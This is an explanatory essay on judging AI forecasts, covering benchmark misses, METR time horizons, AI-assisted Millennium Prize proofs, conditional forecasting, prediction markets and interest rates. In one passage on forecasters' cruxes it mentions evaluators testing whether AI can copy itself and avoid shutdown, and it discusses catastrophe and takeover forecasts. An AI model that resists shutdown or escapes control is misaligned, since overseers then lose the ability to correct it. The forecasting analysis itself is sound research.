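The forecasts missed most clearly on FrontierMath, the set of research-level mathematics problems. Only 23% of the LEAP experts expected AI to score 90% by 2030. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

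The third row uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long tasks would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds a given share of the time. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task length at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that this was already close to what experts and superforecasters expected for the end of the year. Todd had predicted 6 hours, and thought in October that the prediction was on track.

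In the last row, forecasters underestimated the level of AI use but overestimated its growth, so it would be wrong to count this as another case of underestimating AI. Murphy and colleagues explain that panellists saw a starting figure of 2% of work hours, taken from an early version of a study. A later version implied that the true figure for November 2024 was about 4.1%. Forecasters who said 4% therefore thought they were predicting that AI use would double, but it rose by roughly 40%, from about 4.1% to 5.7%.

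*AI 2027*, a very bold scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027, underestimated AI revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Overall, events moved more slowly than in the scenario, at 70–90% of its pace by the estimate that Todd cites. It was still one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, although the part that most people argue about hasn't had time to come true or fail.

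Of the five outcomes Todd formally forecast, three fell within the range he gave and two were far above it. LEAP asks for a range that should contain the outcome half the time, so three out of five is about what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect. Both misses were in the same direction, but that would happen half the time by chance. How far the two outcomes exceeded his ranges is more informative than the number of misses.

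Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible way to handle his uncertainty, but it made every such forecast too low when the faster trend continued. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be closer to a high one than it seems. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

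### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous mathematical problems. Mathematicians had solved one of them by the summer of 2025. LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts of 10%, 20% and 60%. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

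Some forecasters relied on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year or 18 months. Others relied on the Clay Institute's president, who said that June that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them. AI researchers had been even more doubtful. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, which Todd cites, the median forecast for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054.

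AI solved two Millennium Prize problems within three months. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a smooth fluid, initially at rest, can develop a singularity in finite time, which settles the Navier–Stokes problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company wrote the proof out in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and doesn't intend to claim the prize. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library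 endorsed the proof the next day.

Hardly anyone predicted this, even a few months ahead. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an earlier attempt, in which a staff member asked Claude to try to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, though it made progress on a related problem. Anyone who treated that failure as good evidence about the next few years would have been wrong within 15 weeks.

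The LEAP experts' 10% forecast has not yet clearly been tested, because LEAP's question may still resolve no for 2027. The criteria require "credible reports by CMI [the Clay Mathematics Institute] that a solution has been found", and a panel of five mathematicians must agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably indispensable. Under the institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), it will consider a solution only if a suitable outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

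Alpöge posted his proof on his own website as computer code rather than as a conventional paper, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). If a journal published it tomorrow, the two years would end in December 2028. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute thinks a computer's verification isn't enough for the prize, because mathematicians must also understand the proof.

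One superforecaster, Dan Mayland, took the Clay Institute's two-year rule into account. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland, who is also a LEAP researcher, explains that he gave 2027 a probability of only 2% because the rule made a yes almost impossible by then. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

A strict reader of LEAP's criteria would side with Mayland and wait for the institute to apply its rules. A more literal reader could object that the criteria ask for a report that someone has found a solution, and don't mention the prize or the two years. If the Clay Institute says publicly in 2027 that the proof is correct, that might be enough. The choice makes a big difference to the scores:

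| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Log penalty if the question resolves no | Log penalty if it resolves yes |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 2% | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Todd, 7% | 0.07 | 2.66 |
| Median expert, 10% | 0.11 | 2.30 |

Todd's 7% was, as he says, "woefully off" as a view of what AI could do in mathematics, but it may still earn him an excellent score. The 2030 question is more open. A journal would have to publish one of the proofs by the end of 2028, and the Clay Institute would then have to act promptly, but the institute took more than seven years to award its only prize so far.

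The answer depends on how the question is worded. A Metaculus (2024) question asks when an AI "operating independently" will solve one of the problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof probably doesn't qualify because Alpöge guided it, and no journal has published it.

Many of the experts with low forecasts mentioned the two-year rule, so we can't tell how much of their group's 10% reflected doubts about AI and how much reflected that rule. The researchers' median of 2054 is clearer evidence of underestimation, because they were forecasting when the mathematics itself would be done.

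### Claims that came late or not at all

People who run AI companies have often erred in the other direction, predicting advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled predictions in September 2026. Only one was correct, Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Elon Musk of xAI predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that it would be writing 90% of code by the same date, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

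The fourth miss dates from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States instead grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

One hit in five isn't a fair estimate of how often such people are right. The site looks for the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average, and uses AI models to check its verdicts. It is also hard to say exactly when an AI agent has joined the workforce. But these were confident statements by people with access to unreleased systems, and plans based on them would have been bad.

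Todd is less critical of the company leaders. He thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. Hassabis's claim about the Millennium problems fits this pattern. The year and a half he gave ended in July 2026, and the Navier–Stokes proof appeared two months later, though it came from a rival company.

Todd's rule is much less helpful for AGI. Murphy and colleagues describe the company leaders as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, one to four years from 2025. Todd's rule allows each prediction up to three times as long, which extends the range to 2026–2037 and would include most of the disputed forecasts. There is also no reason to think that a correction learned from claims about the next six months applies to claims about the next four years.

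Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast that the leading AI developers' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may even have been too optimistic. Someone who decided in 2025 that every AI forecast was too cautious, and raised them all, would have been more accurate about mathematics but less accurate about GDP.

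### From AI milestones to AGI

This record makes it hard to justify taking a very low probability for an AI milestone at face value. Superforecasters gave 2.3% to the Olympiad gold medal and an average of under 10% to the four AI outcomes in the XPT, and the next set of forecasts was again too low on mathematics, programming and revenue. Anyone who gives an AI benchmark result a 1% chance today should explain why they won't make the same mistake. Anna's 1% for AGI by 2030 comes from the same superforecasters and tournament, so it deserves some of the same suspicion.

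The record of past forecasts doesn't show how much to correct experts' dates for AGI. In mid-2025 the median expert expected AI to need about five and a half years to reach 75% on FrontierMath. It needed at most 14 months, so progress was nearly five times as fast as expected. In spring 2026 LEAP's experts gave 2050 as their median date for AGI, assuming that it arrives this century. Dividing those 24 years by the same factor would bring the date forward to about 2031. But the forecasts for the economy were about right, and a correction based on them would leave the date at 2050.

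There are good reasons to doubt that the FrontierMath correction is the right one. A mathematics benchmark has definite answers that a computer or an expert can check, and companies can train their models on similar problems. AGI, as LEAP defines it, has to outperform leading professionals in every office occupation, and much of that work has no answer key. Mathematics has turned out to be unusually favourable to AI, and it would be a mistake to assume that managing a hospital will be the same. (It would also be a mistake to assume that it won't, given how many people said this about research mathematics.)

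The forecasting questions aren't a random sample of what AI might do, either. People who design benchmarks choose tasks that current models fail but later ones might manage, because a test that nobody will pass for 30 years is of little use. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Forecasters should have paid more attention to that pattern. But we can't use how long benchmarks last to work out how many more AI will have to pass before it can do everything else.

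The misses also weren't independent of one another, because they have a common cause. Models improved faster after 2024 than most people expected, and that improvement raised scores in mathematics and programming, lengthened the tasks that AI could complete, and brought in much of the revenue.

Forecasters have also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society. Nine months after its first survey, LEAP asked again how large that effect would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the average answer had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Both groups' AGI dates come from the second survey, so they already reflect some of the recent progress. Correcting those dates for the mistakes of 2025 would count some of that evidence twice. This problem doesn't apply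 to the XPT's forecasts for AGI by 2030, which date from 2022.

Suppose an onlooker is 80% confident that Anna's 1% probability of AGI by 2030 is right, and sees a 20% chance that superforecasters badly underestimate AI and the right figure is 10%. The onlooker's own probability is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. Now suppose the onlooker treats the XPT's four AI results as a single surprise, which had a 10% chance if superforecasters are well calibrated about AI and a 50% chance if they badly underestimate it. The surprise is five times as likely under the second view, so the onlooker's confidence in that view rises from 20% to about 56%, and their probability of AGI by 2030 rises to 6%.

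That is more than twice the onlooker's starting figure and six times Anna's. But it depends heavily on the onlooker's own assumption that the true figure would be 10% if superforecasters underestimate AI. Someone who assumed 40% instead would get 23% from the same evidence.

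## Evidence that arrives before AGI does

Anna and Ben's forecasts won't be settled until the end of 2030, and many people who use them have to make decisions before then. Those people could watch for early signs of AGI, ask experts what would change their minds, score forecasters against one another, or look at how people bet. Each method produces a number sooner, but relies on assumptions that wouldn't be needed if the outcome were known.

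### Leading indicators

A leading indicator is an earlier result that is more likely if AGI is close. To use one properly, a forecaster writes down in advance how likely the result is if AGI will arrive by the deadline and how likely it is if AGI won't. After seeing whether the result occurs, the forecaster uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that AGI will arrive by the deadline.

Suppose the indicator is that an AI completes half of a set of month-long software projects by the end of 2027. Ben thinks this has an 80% chance of happening if AGI will arrive by the end of 2030, and a 20% chance if it won't. He starts with a 9% probability of AGI. If an AI succeeds, his new probability is

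(0.09 × 0.8) / (0.09 × 0.8 + 0.91 × 0.2) = 0.072 / 0.254 ≈ 28%

If none does, the same calculation gives 2.4%. Ben's original numbers imply a 25% chance of success, and the average of 28% and 2.4%, weighted by the chances of success and failure, is 9% again. Any consistent forecaster's numbers must balance this way. Someone who says success would greatly raise their probability of AGI but failure wouldn't lower it at all has made a mistake.

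Now suppose Anna accepts Ben's 80% and 20%. Success would then raise her probability of AGI from 1% to 3.9%. For both of them, success is good evidence about AGI, because it is four times as likely if AGI is coming as if it isn't. But it is very weak evidence about whose original forecast was better. Anna would have given success a 21% chance and Ben 25%, so success would favour Ben by only 1.2 to 1.

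An indicator is of little use if everyone expects it whether or not AGI is near. If Ben had put the chance of success at 95% with AGI and 90% without it, success would have raised his AGI forecast only from 9% to 9.5%. Failure would have cut it to 4.7%, but he would have thought failure unlikely.

The absence of a result can also be informative. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant AI completing eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. GPT-5, released that month, managed tasks of about two hours and 17 minutes, and Greenblatt concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. Another model passed eight hours the following February, so the missing result was evidence against little beyond the very fastest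 path.

### METR's time horizons

Greenblatt used METR's "50% time horizon", the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long people take. These times are mostly averages for skilled people who completed the tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a working month (about 167 hours) around September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) around October 2028. If it instead doubled about every 196 days, the rate METR found for the period since 2019, it would reach a working year in early 2030.

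These calculations are easy, but the measurements are less solid than they look. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her 14 January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. By 5 March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, decided she had been much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

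The 27 hours that METR reported in November is much closer to her January forecast. But METR had changed the tasks, and a score on harder tasks may not be comparable, so this doesn't show that she was right the first time. Anyone who had promised in January to raise their probability of AGI if the horizon passed 40 hours would now have to argue about which tasks count.

METR had good reason to change the tasks. Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 longest ones at least some of the time, so the old set could hardly distinguish it from a better model. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that spans more than a year of progress at the current rate.

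The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. Even an error that large is equivalent to only about four months of progress. However, the choice of tasks can also affect the growth rate. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

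Extending the trend also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the one before. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI could have made the first increase quickly without being close to making the second.

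Software tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking are also unlike most jobs. METR acknowledges this and expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's in-house horizon was about 12 minutes.

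The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the METR horizons from a general index of benchmark scores. He answers critics who raised the problem of impossible tasks and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of both companies. But his argument suggests that the in-house horizon is a better indicator than another benchmark record. Someone who expects AI to automate research in 2027 should predict that this horizon will soon grow very quickly, while Naam should predict much slower growth. If both sides wrote down a figure for next summer, the result could strongly favour one of them.

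### A year of updates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

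Part of this change came from METR's data. New models had continued the fast recent trend, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that reduction alone brings the date forward by more than six months. He may well have been right, but nobody could have calculated that part of the update in advance.

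In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In their simplest model, the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives a date of May 2028.

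This method makes the finishing point clearer, but its starting point is uncertain. A present uplift of 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study that METR suspects is too low, gives a date of spring 2030. An uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, gives autumn 2027. The three forecasters also used other methods, and their final medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Although they work together and share a model, their medians spanned more than two years.

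In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with the dated predictions in *AI 2027* and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that speed, the rapid takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The 65% figure is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. A scorer should choose between these methods before seeing the results, as with scoring rules.

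The biggest update came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

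This was a real test because the probability was on record before the result. If METR's estimate is right, Gillies's rule with a 5% limit would reject all three forecasters' versions of the model for being too slow. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. After METR's assessment, he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

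But METR's estimate is very uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times, and at the bottom of that range the model's failure would be much less clear. Outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

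Rejecting a model doesn't show what should replace it, either. One of the group's new methods keeps only the simulated futures in which AI's contribution matches METR's estimate, and gives February 2027 as the median date for a superhuman AI researcher. But very few of the model's futures had been that fast, so this method relies on extreme cases from a model that had just failed. Other methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The group investigated why the model had been wrong but couldn't reach a strong conclusion.

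### Asking what would change people's minds

Forecasters can look for good indicators by asking conditional questions, such as "How likely is AGI by 2030 if AI can do month-long research projects by 2027?" The answers show which events would most change each forecaster's estimate. A "conditional tree" arranges such questions in sequence, with a probability on each branch.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this approach in *Conditional Trees* (2024). Its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about what would change their views of AI risk, then wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. Eight superforecasters estimated how each possible answer would affect their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from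 forecasting platforms. This result depends on the judgement of eight people, and the interview questions may still provide little information in absolute terms.

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, in a project it described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven were "concerned" and eleven, mostly superforecasters, were "skeptical". They read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks, and the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project. The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

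The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why their views changed so little. The two groups also agreed about AI's long-run abilities, both giving about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

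The institute asked both groups for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the median pair of participants' disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, though often debated, weren't strong cruxes.

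Five per cent is less of a failure than it sounds, because arithmetic limits how much any question could do. A skeptic whose probability is 0.12% can't expect to be persuaded. If some event would raise their probability to 20%, they can give that event at most a 0.6% chance (0.12 / 20), because otherwise their present probability would have to be higher. Anna, however, could give up to an 11% chance to an event that would raise her 1% to Ben's 9%, so she and Ben have a much better hope of finding a useful question about AGI.

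If Anna and Ben disagree about how likely short-term AGI is, they should look for an event to which they assign different probabilities. Suppose they both gave an event a 25% chance, and neither result would put Anna's probability of AGI above Ben's. Each expects their own probability of AGI to stay the same on average, and because they agree on the event's chances, they expect the gap between them to stay the same too. Such an event could reduce the expected gap only if they disagreed about how likely it was, and then the result would surprise one of them more than the other.

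A pilot study by METR and the institute, published in August 2025, came closer to finding a shared crux. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would bring as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts both larger computers and better methods.

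| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The participants thought they would learn little from a better-than-human score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected AI to achieve one by 2027. Success on month-long projects would nearly eliminate the gap between the groups, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their views. METR therefore says that seeing whether AI can do such projects resolves most of this disagreement.

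That is true only if AI succeeds. If both groups gave success a 25% chance and AI then failed, the superforecasters' probability should fall to about 4.7% while the experts' would stay near 20%, widening the gap from 12 points to 15. This calculation treats each group's median as one person's forecast, which is only roughly right. The projects could still be an excellent test, but the groups should know beforehand that one result would leave them further apart.

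Superforecasters and experts also disagreed about what would happen next. The study covered four extreme events, including unprecedented changes in energy use and disasters on the scale of Covid. Superforecasters put the probability of each below 0.5%, and experts put it above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. Experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, while superforecasters were split.

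METR calls these results suggestive because the sample was small. A more general weakness of conditional forecasts is that people have to guess how they would react to something that hasn't happened. When it does happen, it usually comes with other news that the question didn't mention. Someone could sincerely say in 2025 that month-long projects would convince them, then notice in 2027 that all the projects had unusually clear instructions.

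### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for long-run questions, lets organisers score forecasts before the outcome is known. They put skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median. If you believe the others are well informed and trying to be accurate, your best guess about the truth is also a good guess about their answer.

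Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. On questions with checkable answers, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded under an ordinary proper scoring rule. The researchers also had two separate teams of skilled forecasters use the method to estimate how many deaths different Covid policies would have led to, a question that nobody could ever resolve. The two teams gave similar estimates.

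Agreement between two groups doesn't show that either is right, however. Suppose that in 2022 Mona gave AI a 40% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, while Nils gave it 2%. The XPT superforecasters' median was 2.3%. If forecasts were scored by their squared distance from that median, Mona's penalty would have been 0.142 and Nils's almost zero. But AI reached the gold-medal standard, so their Brier penalties were 0.36 for Mona and 0.96 for Nils.

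In practice, if Mona knew what superforecasters tend to think about AI, the rule would probably have encouraged her to write 2% as well. Nobody would then have learned that she disagreed, which is worse than her losing. The organiser can reduce this risk by asking separately for her own probability, but has no immediate way to score it.

Another method is designed to reward knowledge that most people lack. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people for their own answer and how many others will agree, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, and the method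 correctly selects it.

The method works when the minority knows something and also knows that others don't. People who expect AGI soon often think the public disagrees with them, but so do members of many mistaken movements. The method can't distinguish informed minorities from those that merely know their view is unusual.

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mainly because a change of mind among people they trust would suggest that important new information had appeared. That is a sensible reason to pay attention to peers, but only if some of them examine the evidence themselves.

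### Prices and bets

Betting seems to avoid this problem, because someone who disagrees with the crowd can profit by being right. But when an event is unlikely or years away, the price of a bet can be a bad estimate of its probability, even if every trader is well informed. If a ticket that pays $1 when AGI arrives costs 9 cents, the probability may be far from the 9% that people often infer from the price.

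Suppose Anna and Ben can trade tickets that pay out at the end of 2030, four years from now, and could otherwise earn 4% a year without risk. A dollar invested safely would grow to about $1.17. Ben thinks a "yes" ticket has a 9% chance of paying $1, so he should buy one only if it costs less than 7.7 cents (0.09 / 1.17). Anna thinks a "no" ticket has a 99% chance of paying $1, so she should pay at most 84.6 cents for it, which corresponds to a price of at least 15.4 cents for "yes". No price gives them both a reason to trade, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of nine.

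Even someone certain that AGI wouldn't arrive by then would have no reason to bet against it at any price below about 14.5%. Some exchanges reduce this distortion by paying interest on traders' money. Fees increase it, since a fee of one cent per ticket would consume all the profit from betting against an event priced at 1%, even if its true chance were zero.

Traders also have to guess how someone will resolve the question. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the market *Will we get AGI before 2026?* stood at 1.1% in one surviving copy of the page. Its creator had defined AGI as a system that could learn quickly and from experience, and perform any intellectual task a human can. The creator then deleted their account, leaving this market and more than 20 sister markets with nobody to interpret the definition.

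A moderator asked the traders whether the markets should copy another market that used a demanding Turing test. Some objected that they had bet on "no" because they didn't think a Turing test would count. Others preferred to define AGI as AI that could replace a remote worker, but one trader replied that such an AI might still be unable to learn quickly. The moderator disclosed a large bet on "no". Cancelling the markets would have avoided choosing a definition, but a trader pointed out that it would also take back profits people had already made. Some of the 1.1% price may therefore have reflected the chance of an unexpected ruling, which matters a great deal when the price is so low.

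AGI may also change what the winnings are worth. Suppose Ben expects to be much richer if AGI arrives, so that an extra dollar would be worth half as much to him. He would treat his 9% as if it were about 4.7% when deciding whether to bet. If he expected AGI to kill him, he wouldn't buy a "yes" ticket at any price. But someone who expects to lose their job to AI might value the dollar more if AGI arrives, and would pay extra for the ticket as insurance.

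In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked for signs of investors' expectations about AI in real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. They argue that these rates should rise if investors expect either a very good or a very bad outcome from AI, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to be dead. If everyone saves less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

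A simple version of the standard model shows the size of the effect. If *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth in people's consumption over the next year, then

1/(1 + *r*) = 0.99 × the expected value of 1/(1 + *g*)

where 0.99 reflects a mild preference for consuming now. With certain growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. A 10% chance that AI will raise that year's growth to 30% increases the rate to 5.3%. A 10% chance of extinction instead, with 2% growth otherwise, increases it to 14.5%.

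Bonds also partly solve the problem of worthless winnings. An investor who expects rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds and collect the profit as soon as other investors come to agree, possibly years before AGI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real rates have tended to be higher in countries with faster expected growth. When they first presented the argument in January 2023, they concluded that low long-term rates meant markets weren't expecting transformative AI within 30 years.

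That conclusion depends on investors having thought about AI and being able to make money from their views. An investor who expects everyone else to notice only when AGI arrives can't profit before then. The argument also concerns explosive growth or extinction, and AI could match professionals at most office work for some time before causing either. Workers who feared for their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down.

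Interest rates also can't settle Anna and Ben's disagreement, because their forecasts imply similar rates. Spread evenly over four years, Ben's 9% is about 2.3% a year and Anna's 1% is about 0.25%. If AGI's arrival meant a year of 30% growth, the model would give a rate of about 3.5% under Ben's view and 3.1% under Anna's. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily hide this difference. High rates therefore wouldn't show that investors expected AGI, and rates could be normal even if the chance of AGI were high enough to worry governments.

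### Plans tied to triggers

A government can make plans without determining whether Anna or Ben is right. Sarma and colleagues recommend that it prepare for several possible futures and decide in advance which observable events would make it reconsider. For example, they say planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if an AI completes multiweek software projects on its own, or if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

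They would also use different evidence for different decisions. New AI abilities should guide security measures, especially where they help attackers more than defenders. Changes in employment and productivity can guide policy on jobs. Governments should keep investing in innovation whatever they believe about timelines. Anna and Ben could agree on all of this without changing their probabilities.

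But the triggers need definitions as precise as those in a good forecasting question. A 27-hour time horizon is about three and a half working days, well short of several weeks. However, Cotra noted in March that AI agents had already written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, though she described these as extremely well-specified tasks. Officials could therefore claim that AI had or hadn't passed the multiweek test, depending on whether they wanted to act.

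The research trigger depends on information that only the companies have. Sarma and colleagues want companies to track how much of their research AI is doing, in a format they could share if necessary, because outside estimates would be far less reliable. The researchers recognise that a company may not want to go first. Anthropic's redactions show how much can remain hidden even when the company lets an independent evaluator look.

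A trigger also has to go off early enough to act on. At the present doubling time, the horizon would go from 80 hours, or two working weeks, to a full working year in about 17 months. If a new safety agency took two years to set up, a government that waited for the two-week mark to start would not have it ready by the one-year mark. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent monitoring of several imperfect indicators for this reason.

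Forecasts can also change the future they describe, a problem that Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. A prediction of AGI in 2028 might attract investment and bring AGI closer, or alarm governments into slowing it down. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast quickly because they thought it urgent to pause or slow frontier AI development. Their forecast is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing progress by much. If governments took their advice, the forecast would have helped to make that condition false.

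In the adversarial collaboration, warnings about AI apparently made the danger seem smaller to a few participants, which is a small example of this effect. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates of the probability of catastrophe during the project, and three of them said it was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

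Forecasters can make reflexivity easier to handle by giving separate probabilities for the main choices governments might make. Ben might give AGI a 12% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if nobody slows it down and a 3% chance if governments do. He might also put the chance that they will at one in three, which gives his overall 9%. If governments intervene in 2028, a scorer can use the 3%, and Ben can't claim afterwards that he had expected the intervention.
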